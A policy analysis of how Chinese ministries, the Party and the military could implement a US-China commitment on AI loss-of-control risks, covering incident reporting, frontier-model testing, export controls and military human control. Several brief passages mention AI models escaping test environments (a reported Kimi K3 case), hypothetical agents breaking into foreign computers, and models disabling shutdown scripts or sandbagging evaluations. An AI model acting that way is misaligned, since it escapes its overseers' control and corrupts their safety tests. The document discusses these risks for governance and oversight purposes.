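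*Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Bessent as saying that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".

Xinhua's Chinese account of the meeting does not mention military AI. Xinhua reported that Xi called on both countries to communicate and coordinate more closely, guard against AI safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". It also reported that Trump hoped to cooperate on "super intelligence" (超级智能), using the American term for his remarks and the usual Chinese term for Xi's.

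| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology (September) | Both leaders agreed on "super intelligence" | "Artificial intelligence"; China respects the American wording |
| Dialogue (September) | On risks and benefits; next meeting by November | On risks and benefits; next round in November |
| Incidents (September) | Channel for "SI incidents" | Channel for "AI-related incidents" |
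| Military AI (November) | Humans involved in military decisions; no autonomous major military actions | Not mentioned |
| Human control in general (November) | Bessent expected an exchange on keeping "human judgment" in command | Xi called for AI always to remain under human control |

Xi may have agreed even though the passage is missing from China's account, since official accounts of such meetings are selective and his general sentence is broad enough to cover weapons. Bessent's version is also plausible because Xi had already agreed in Lima to human control over nuclear weapons. But China confirmed the Lima commitment in its own statement, whereas the public knows of the Shenzhen understanding mainly from an American minister's television interview. If a dispute arose, China could say it had promised only what its own account contains.

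Even Bessent's words are ambiguous. They call for human involvement in every military decision but rule out autonomy only in "major" actions. A ship's defence system that shoots down incoming missiles by itself might violate the broader principle without taking a major action. "Involved" could mean that an officer approves each strike, or only that an officer watches and can intervene. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

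### Did the November round take place?

The September plan called for another round of the AI dialogue in November. On 10 November, Bessent said in New York that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. The Straits Times reported that he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command.

Neither government appears to have announced since then that the round took place. He Lifeng attended the leaders' meeting on 19 November, according to Xinhua, and Bessent was also in Shenzhen, so the two could easily have discussed AI there. That would be different from a working session in which specialists compared testing methods. He Lifeng led the Chinese side in September and would be the obvious person to lead it in November, but this has not been publicly confirmed.

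The incident channel is just as unclear. Bessent wanted it to let either side send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its models, but Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough and what each side would have to tell the other. China has not publicly named a ministry to run the channel. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found on 17 November that public statements did not identify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

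Whether the channel is useful depends on these details. Suppose a Chinese company's agent breaks out of a test environment and gets into computers in the United States. Within hours, someone in Beijing has to hear of it from the company, judge that it is serious and have permission to tell the Americans. If the Chinese contact is an office that handles trade talks, it will depend on other agencies for the facts. If the contact is a technical agency, its staff may understand the incident but need political approval to report it.

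The record of earlier hotlines is also a reason for caution. The two countries' defence ministries agreed on a direct telephone link in 2008. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the defence ministers, and China declined.

### What a statement by Xi sets in motion

Xi's words in Shenzhen have no rank among Chinese legal texts, so a ministry could not cite them under Article 91 of the Legislation Law as the basis for new duties on companies. They can still influence ministries, because ministry officials answer to the Party.

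The effect is strongest when Xi speaks to officials about their own work, in a speech to a Party meeting or a written comment on a report. Party committees within the ministries then study the instruction, and the ministries add it to their work plans and report back to the leadership. If they need a binding text, they find a legal basis for it and draft a rule. The 2023 measures on generative AI followed this pattern, since their official explanation put the leadership's instructions alongside four statutes.

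In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo, the Party's top 24 or so officials, that China should speed up its AI laws and policies. He also called for systems of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response to keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable". Version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework called for the same three systems in September 2026, but only as guidance. The speech probably influenced the drafters, although they may have had technical reasons for the same advice.

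The Shenzhen statement is a weaker signal than the Politburo speech. Xi was addressing Trump, and he did not assign a task to any Chinese agency or set a deadline. His wording was also similar to that of the Global AI Governance Initiative, which he launched in October 2023 and which asked developers to ensure that AI always remains under human control.

Xi repeated the phrase three years later to the president of the United States, China's main rival in AI, which at least shows that the leadership still stands behind it. An official who wants companies to test whether their models obey a stop command can now quote Xi. Other officials could hardly object to the aim, though they could still argue about the cost, the timing and which ministry should be in charge.

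A clearer instruction may come from the wider agreement in Shenzhen. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that the two sides will draw up an action plan for their relationship, and that Xi stressed the need for concrete action on what the leaders had agreed. If the plan includes AI, the State Council would have to assign someone to carry out that part.

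### The legislature and the understandings with Washington

The NPC Standing Committee had no visible role in the understandings with the United States. It met about six weeks after the Washington summit, but Xinhua's list of its votes on 6 November includes none on the AI dialogue or the incident channel. The Shenzhen meeting came 13 days after that session, and there has been no public sign of a vote on the meeting's results either.

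Chinese law does not seem to require ratification of the understandings with Washington. The two governments announced the September results in separate statements with different wording and have published no joint text that both signed, so the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress had no agreement to ratify. Calling a promise an "understanding" would not by itself avoid ratification, because the treaty law covers treaties, agreements and other documents of the same nature, whatever their title.

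That could change if the two sides put the incident channel in writing. They have already agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to the Chinese statement reported by ABC News. A similar memorandum on AI incidents might count as an agreement under the treaty law. Even then, State Council approval or a filing would probably be enough, unless the text conflicted with a Chinese statute or the parties chose to require ratification.

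## Which Chinese body would carry out a commitment on loss of control

Suppose China and the United States made a political commitment to reduce the risk of losing control of AI. In this hypothetical version, each government would promise to:

- make developers test frontier models for self-replication and evasion of oversight before using them internally
- report serious incidents to the other government within 48 hours
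- restrict the transfer or open release of dangerous models
- keep humans in charge of military uses of AI

No single Chinese ministry could carry out all four promises. The industry ministry would probably lead on testing, the CAC on incidents, the Commerce Ministry on transfers and the Central Military Commission on weapons. Their powers are very unequal. The Commerce Ministry can block the export of a technology until it grants a licence, while the industry ministry's ethics rules set no fine for a laboratory that skips a safety test.

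### Tests before a model's first internal use

The CAC has the most experience checking AI models, but its main AI rules apply only to services for the public. The 2026 measures on ethics review also cover research, and they put the industry ministry in charge of AI ethics. The industry and science ministries can amend the list of projects that need a further check by government experts. They could add frontier models to it and tell reviewers to ask for the results of particular tests.

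The ministries would first have to define a frontier model. They could borrow a definition from the draft export controls that the Commerce Ministry published in October 2026. The magazine article *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (Rong, 2026) reports that a large model falls under those controls if it meets any of three conditions: its training took at least 10^26 calculations, it has at least 2 trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), or it ranks among the ten most capable in the world. A developer can work out the first two figures before training ends, so it would have time to prepare the tests. The ranking is less useful because nobody can rank a model until it has been tested.

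Chinese researchers already know how to run some of these tests. In 2024, a team at Fudan University tested whether language models could copy themselves, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory has tested models for self-replication and deception. The government could also turn to the China AI Safety and Development Association, the country's closest counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and other countries. It was launched around the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, and its members include Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a research academy under the industry ministry.

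The association can bring experts together, compare testing methods and speak with foreign institutes, but it cannot make rules, demand access to a company's model or punish anyone. Its members could gain some authority by hosting ethics review centres, which can approve or reject a project in place of a company's own committee. But a company with a suitable committee does not have to use a centre for the first review. Some of the association's members also develop models themselves, so they would be reviewing their competitors' projects.

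Outside testing can find problems that a developer has missed or not disclosed. In August 2026, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the controls of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, according to The Straits Times. Under the hypothetical commitment, Moonshot would have had to run a comparable test before its own staff began using the model. Chinese standards allow developers to hire outside assessors and envisage evaluation bodies and security researchers testing open models, but they don't require developers to give outside testers access before internal use.

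The largest gap is in penalties. If a laboratory skipped the test but did nothing else wrong, officials would probably have to rely on the Law on Scientific and Technological Progress. Under that law, they can end a project, recover state money and bar the people responsible from state-funded research for a time. These measures would deter a university far more than a private company that pays for its own training runs.

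### From the laboratory to the other government

The CAC already has a system that could be used for the first part of an incident report. Its measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents, in effect since 1 November 2025, give operators of critical infrastructure one hour to report a sufficiently serious incident and most other network operators four hours. A laboratory that runs its own computer network probably counts as a network operator even if it offers nothing to the public. CNCERT, the emergency response centre that led the work on version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, has staff who can investigate an intrusion.

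If an AI agent broke out of a test and damaged another company's systems, the CAC could therefore expect a report within hours. It could not expect one if staff noticed in time that a model had disabled its shutdown script or deliberately done badly in an evaluation, because an event that harms no network or data hardly fits the definition of a cybersecurity incident. A report of such an event might still be the most useful warning the other government could receive.

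The police would also have a role, because the Ministry of Public Security investigates computer intrusions. Its officers can collect evidence from a company, but existing hacking offences generally require intent. If an AI agent broke into a bank's computers on its own and its developer had only been careless, prosecutors might have nobody to charge under those provisions.

China's general emergency system only partly covers AI. The national emergency plan, which the Party leadership and the State Council revised in early 2025, mentions AI safety alongside dangers such as epidemics and cyberattacks. Such a plan assigns officials work and requires them to prepare, but it is a poor basis for penalising a company that doesn't report a problem. The Emergency Response Law covers natural disasters, accidents, public health incidents and threats to public safety. It treats AI as a tool for dealing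 with emergencies but does not make AI failures a separate category. A serious failure could still count as an accident if it cut off electricity or injured people.

The NPC Standing Committee amended the Emergency Response Law on 6 November 2026, in a single decision that changed 15 laws. Xinhua's report on the vote mentions no provision on AI. Decisions that amend so many laws usually make small, related changes, so this one probably did not create a new system for AI incidents.

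### The state security minister's proposal

A body that monitored AI risks nationwide could help with incidents that companies fail to report. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, proposed something like this in September 2026 in a magazine that the CAC publishes. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that Chen called for an "AI security supervision platform" to monitor risks and give early warnings. He also called for closer coordination among departments, stronger security reviews and faster work on specific AI laws.

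The dangers Chen describes come mostly from people who use AI against China. They include political rumours spread by hostile groups with generative AI, faster discovery of software weaknesses, and automated collection of sensitive data by foreign intelligence agencies. Chen also warns that Chinese users leak data when they put it into foreign AI products, and says more than 500 million people in China had used AI products by June. The Straits Times reported that the article named two American models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as possible threats to China's critical infrastructure.

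The platform could detect a dangerous model as well as a hacker, since an escaped agent and a human intruder may leave similar traces. But Chen's proposal, as China Daily describes it, does not specify which department would run the platform or whether companies would have to connect their systems to it. By publishing in the CAC's magazine, Chen at least avoided presenting it as a plan for the Ministry of State Security alone.

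China's intelligence and counter-espionage laws oblige companies to cooperate with that ministry, so it could probably learn about a dangerous model faster than a civilian regulator that had to wait for a filing. It would be a difficult partner for the second promise, though, because an agency that regards advanced American models as a threat has good reason to keep details of Chinese failures from Washington, and it can argue that they are state secrets.

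Companies could not freely warn the Americans about an escaped agent. A 2021 rule from the industry ministry, the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security forbids them to give unpublished information about software vulnerabilities to foreign organisations, except the maker of the affected product, and the agent may well have used such a vulnerability. The Chinese government would therefore have to send the report to the US government, after someone had removed the technical details that China wanted to protect.

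China has not publicly named the body that will run the incident channel with Washington. The Foreign Ministry could send a warning but would rely on other agencies for its contents. To meet a 48-hour deadline, the State Council or the Party leadership would have to name one office, require the Cyberspace Administration, the police and state security to inform it, and let it send a first warning before those agencies agreed on the cause. None of this requires a statute as long as the warning contains no protected secrets, but each agency would have to give up some control over its information.

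### The Commerce Ministry's controls on exporting models

Officials began discussing limits on foreign access to China's best models months before they published anything. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* reports that the Commerce Ministry led these closed meetings in June 2026 and that the NDRC was also involved. The options ranged from light registration to keeping the most capable future models in China. In July, Reuters reported that officials had consulted companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI, and were also considering limits on unreleased models (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026).

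On 16 October the Commerce Ministry and the science ministry published their draft, which would add 40 technologies to the catalogue of those that companies may not export, or may export only with permission. Twenty-three concern AI, and the others concern solar power and biomedicine. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) counts 14 additions to the banned list and 26 to the restricted list.

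The ministries chose a much milder approach than keeping the best models at home. The draft treats the same model differently depending on how it goes abroad:

| What a company wants to do | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Export technology with which AI generates and alters malicious code | Banned |
| Export a large model trained on China's "core data" | Banned |
| Export a high-performance agent built for defence, core government work or critical infrastructure | Banned |
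| Install a restricted model on a foreign customer's computers | Needs a licence |
| Install it on the company's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| Publish restricted AI technology as open source | Automatic licence |
| Share technology that is already public | Outside the controls |
| Let foreigners use a restricted model through an app, a website or a programming interface | Outside the controls |

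The restricted list also covers models of any size trained on "important data", and agents that reach certain levels of ability. For instance, Rong lists planning systems that can break a task into at least 20 steps with at least 80% accuracy and complete at least 90% of those steps. For computing centres, the draft targets the technology that connects and manages clusters of 10,000 or more AI chips.

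One of the official reasons for the controls is to keep AI under human control. In the Commerce Ministry's published answers, a spokesperson cites AI that writes malicious code by itself, which could harm both China and humanity if a criminal group obtained it. The ministry also wants to work with other countries against the "proliferation and loss-of-control risks" of AI. Other parts of the draft are more about protecting secrets and China's technical lead. Cui Fan, a trade professor quoted by Global Times, sees the catalogue partly as a way to stop foreigners from "cherry-picking" advanced Chinese technology.

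### How open release escapes most of the controls

The automatic licence for open-source publication is the main weakness of these controls as a way to keep the third promise. The Commerce Ministry describes the process as close to "export upon declaration" (即报即出). Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone abroad can copy them, remove the safeguards and pass them on. The ministry cannot recall the copies, and under the draft its controls do not cover the published technology.

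Rong reports that Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 each have more than 2 trillion parameters, so all three meet the condition on size. Rong nevertheless expects the open versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max to face no real restriction, while ERNIE 5.0 cannot use the exemption because Baidu has kept it closed. Kimi K3, which got around a British test environment, could therefore be distributed more freely than a closed model that its developer can still update or switch off.

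One reason for this choice is that open publication helps Chinese models spread abroad, where low prices and growing ability have made them popular. The ministry also says it wants to support open-source innovation. It promises easier exports for joint projects among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, the new body in Shanghai, which would be hard to combine with strict limits on sharing models. The exemption for technology that is already public is sensible, since a licence cannot make a published file secret again. A commitment on dangerous models could keep that exemption but would have to change the automatic licence for new releases.

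The ministries could make that change without a new law. Article 20 of the Foreign Trade Law requires the Commerce Ministry to write and adjust the catalogue with other departments, so they could remove the automatic licence for any model that failed a test for self-replication or escape. The licence requirement also has a firm legal basis in a State Council regulation, which has applied it to restricted technologies since 2002. Under that regulation, exporters who ignore the requirement can be prosecuted for existing crimes such as smuggling, and few of China's AI rules carry penalties that strong.

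The Commerce Ministry would still need someone to decide which models are dangerous. The draft's conditions cover a model's size, ranking, data and ability, but not whether it obeys its operators. The ministry has little reason to test for that itself, so the third promise depends on the industry ministry and its evaluators keeping the first. Export powers also leave one Chinese company free to sell a dangerous model to another.

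### Registration and the sale of whole companies

The registration requirement took effect on 16 October, before the catalogue was final. Companies must register with the Commerce Ministry before exporting a listed technology, and the rule includes exports they had begun but not finished. They decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list. Registration covers selling a technology to a foreigner, licensing it for use abroad, and a change that puts its owner under foreign control.

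Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights", according to an account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, quotes the post and notes that neither company immediately confirmed it to Reuters. The word "rights" suggests that registration works as a form of approval, since a company that only has to give officials information does not need to obtain a right from them. The CAC's filings for chatbots have also raised the question of whether filing amounts to approval. The ministry has a stronger legal basis here than the CAC, because it relies on Articles 18 and 20 of the Foreign Trade Law rather than on a departmental rule alone.

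The catalogue can change quickly. Clifford Chance's *The legal landscape for artificial intelligence in mainland China* describes how the Commerce Ministry added AI-related technologies to the restricted list in August 2020, three weeks after an executive order by President Trump. These included technology that analyses data to recommend content to users. The next revision was much slower. Covington's *China revises catalogue of technologies prohibited or restricted from export* (2023) shows that a draft from December 2022 became final a year later, with 134 controlled items instead of 164. An urgent change required by a commitment would be more like the 2020 one, but companies would have little chance to object.

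The NDRC has a different power, over foreign investment. Manus, a Chinese developer of AI agents, moved its headquarters and main staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025. That December, the American company Meta announced it would buy Manus for 2–2.5 billion dollars. Several Chinese ministries began an investigation within two weeks, Rong reports. In April 2026, the NDRC's office for reviewing the security of foreign investments prohibited the purchase and told the parties to undo it. Manus announced in August that it would remain independent.

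The NDRC can therefore stop a foreign company from acquiring a dangerous model along with its developer, even after the developer has moved abroad. It could act in the Manus case because there was a large, public deal to prohibit. It would have found it much harder to act if the engineers had put their model on the internet.

### Military uses

The Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces and which Xi chairs, would carry out the fourth promise. It exists under both a Party name and a state name, with the same members. The Legislation Law lets it issue military regulations that apply inside the armed forces, so unlike the civilian ministries, it could require a commander's approval for every attack that an AI system recommends. It would not have to ask the State Council or the legislature first.

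Other bodies would have smaller parts. The Foreign Ministry would negotiate the commitment and explain it abroad. In September, Sun Lei, China's deputy permanent representative to the United Nations, urged governments to be cautious with military AI to avoid miscalculation and an arms race, The Straits Times reports. The industry ministry, which oversees the agency that regulates defence manufacturers, could write requirements for human control into their product standards.

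The armed forces have their own laboratories and testing grounds, and probably the skill to check whether a weapon waits for a human decision, though outsiders cannot judge how well they do it. The difficult part is agreeing on what an officer must do and giving the other side some reason to believe it happens. An officer who has five seconds to approve a target is formally in charge but may only confirm the machine's choice. The commission could set a minimum time or require the officer to see the evidence, but foreign governments would still have to rely on its assurances.

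A military commitment also needs to specify where the civilian rules stop applying. A company might sell the same general model to hospitals and to the army. The industry ministry could demand a test before the company used the model, but the Central Military Commission would decide what happened after delivery to the army. If the two bodies didn't share their results, they might not notice that a defect found in a hospital also affected a weapon.

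### Who could make the ministries work together

Several ministries of equal rank would have to cooperate on the first three promises, and none of them can give orders to the others. The State Council can settle disputes among its own departments. But the CAC is the office of a Party commission and the armed forces do not answer to the State Council, so the Party would have to coordinate the commitment as a whole.

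At least four Party commissions could claim part of the task:

- The Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission already has the CAC as its office, which makes it the natural choice for testing and incidents.
- The Central National Security Commission brings together the security agencies. In May 2023 it called for better management of the security risks of AI.
- The Central Science and Technology Commission, which the Party created in 2023, sets priorities for research.
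- The Central Foreign Affairs Commission directs relations with Washington.

Xi could also give the work to a vice-premier or to a new group. He Lifeng, who led the AI dialogue in September, already has contacts with Washington, but a trade negotiator is not an obvious choice to supervise laboratories. A new group would be easy to set up, but ministries might then have to consult one more body before sending a warning.

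The review that stopped the Manus deal is a more practical template. Several ministries take part, but one office at the NDRC receives the case and announces the result. A similar office for AI could keep the list of frontier models, receive test results and incident reports, and tell the Commerce Ministry which models should not leave the country. The CAC could house this office because it has the filing system and CNCERT's engineers, or the industry ministry could because it oversees research. Each would probably resist giving the job to the other, although this is a guess based on their overlapping duties.

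### Which duties need more than a departmental rule

Ministries could begin much of the work under their existing powers. They would need the State Council to introduce licences inside China or large new fines, and the legislature to create new crimes.

| Step | Lowest text that would be enough | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Add frontier models to the expert list for ethics review | Notice from the industry and science ministries | The measures let them amend the list |
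| Require reports of AI incidents that damage networks or data | Departmental rule from the CAC | The Cybersecurity Law already covers such incidents |
| Require reports of deception or resistance to shutdown that did no damage | State Council decision or regulation, to be safe | The existing statutes give weak support |
| End the automatic licence for publishing dangerous models | Change to the export catalogue | The Foreign Trade Law gives the power |
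| Require a permit to train or internally use a frontier model | State Council decision or regulation | A ministry cannot create a licence |
| Fine developers millions of yuan for skipping a test | State Council regulation | The fine is far above the ceiling for departmental rules |
| Imprison managers who hide a loss of control | Law | Only a law can create a crime |
| Require human approval of attacks | Order or regulation of the Central Military Commission | It commands the armed forces |

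The first step is easy but weak, because the ethics measures are probably only a normative document. The State Council could give the ministries a firmer basis by issuing a short decision that directs them to supervise frontier models. It would not need to write a full AI regulation first.

Requiring a permit for internal use would change the most. A developer can now train a model, give it to its programmers and let it work on the next model before any outside official has looked at it. Under a permit system, the developer would have to wait for approval first. The State Council would have to choose an agency with enough skilled staff to decide within weeks, because Chinese companies would complain loudly if their American competitors faced no similar delay.

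### Would a promise hold without a new statute?

Sceptics can argue that China cannot enforce a promise it has not put into law, and the first duty is their best evidence. A private laboratory could skip a self-replication test today and probably face no fine, no matter how firmly Xi had promised Trump that AI would stay under human control. Neither the agent guidelines nor the AI Safety Governance Framework has penalties.

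The claim is too strong for promises that fit existing laws. On 9 October 2025 the Commerce Ministry and the customs administration announced new export controls, including on equipment for processing rare earths. After trade talks with the United States in Malaysia, China suspended the controls but kept the legal framework in place, as the law firm Pillsbury explains. The government made a concession to Washington without passing a statute. But officials only had to stop enforcing a rule, which is easier than making dozens of companies run a test they have never had to run.

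A statute would also help the Americans less than the argument assumes. They could not sue a Chinese laboratory in a Chinese court for breaking a promise between governments. They would want to know whether the tests took place and what the results were, and a law that kept this information secret would help them no more than a confidential ministry order.

Others may conclude, also with good evidence, that the Party's decision is all that matters. Officials discussed limits on unreleased models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI before any draft rule existed, and these companies depend so much on the government's goodwill that they would probably have followed a firm request. The armed forces answer to a commission that the Party's leader chairs, so an order from that commission may be enough to carry out the fourth promise.

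But officials have repeatedly turned political decisions into legal texts when they wanted many companies to comply. After the Manus case, the State Council issued a regulation on investment abroad, in force since 1 July 2026, and the two ministries then published their draft catalogue. In Rong's account, the regulation governs what companies do, and the catalogue lists in advance the technologies the state wants to protect. The published texts give other developers a figure for parameters and a list of exempt activities, which a private warning to Manus would not have done.

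Even the minister of state security wants more legislation. Chen complained that AI was developing faster than existing laws, which made regulation harder, and called for specific rules on research, development, use and supervision. This suggests that Party instructions don't make statutes unnecessary, because if they did, the head of China's main civilian intelligence agency would be among the last people to need statutes. Chen may only have been repeating official policy, but that policy is itself a decision by the Party to use law.

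Sheehan makes a similar point about outsiders who dismiss Chinese AI rules because the Party can ignore them. Sheehan accepts that the Party has this power, but argues that the detailed requirements still change how companies build and release products. A political instruction to "prevent loss of control" leaves an engineer to guess which test to run, how often, and what result would stop the project. Party leaders could call in the heads of the ten largest developers and tell them what they expect, but local officials dealing with a small laboratory that rents its computing power would need a written rule and a penalty for breaking it.
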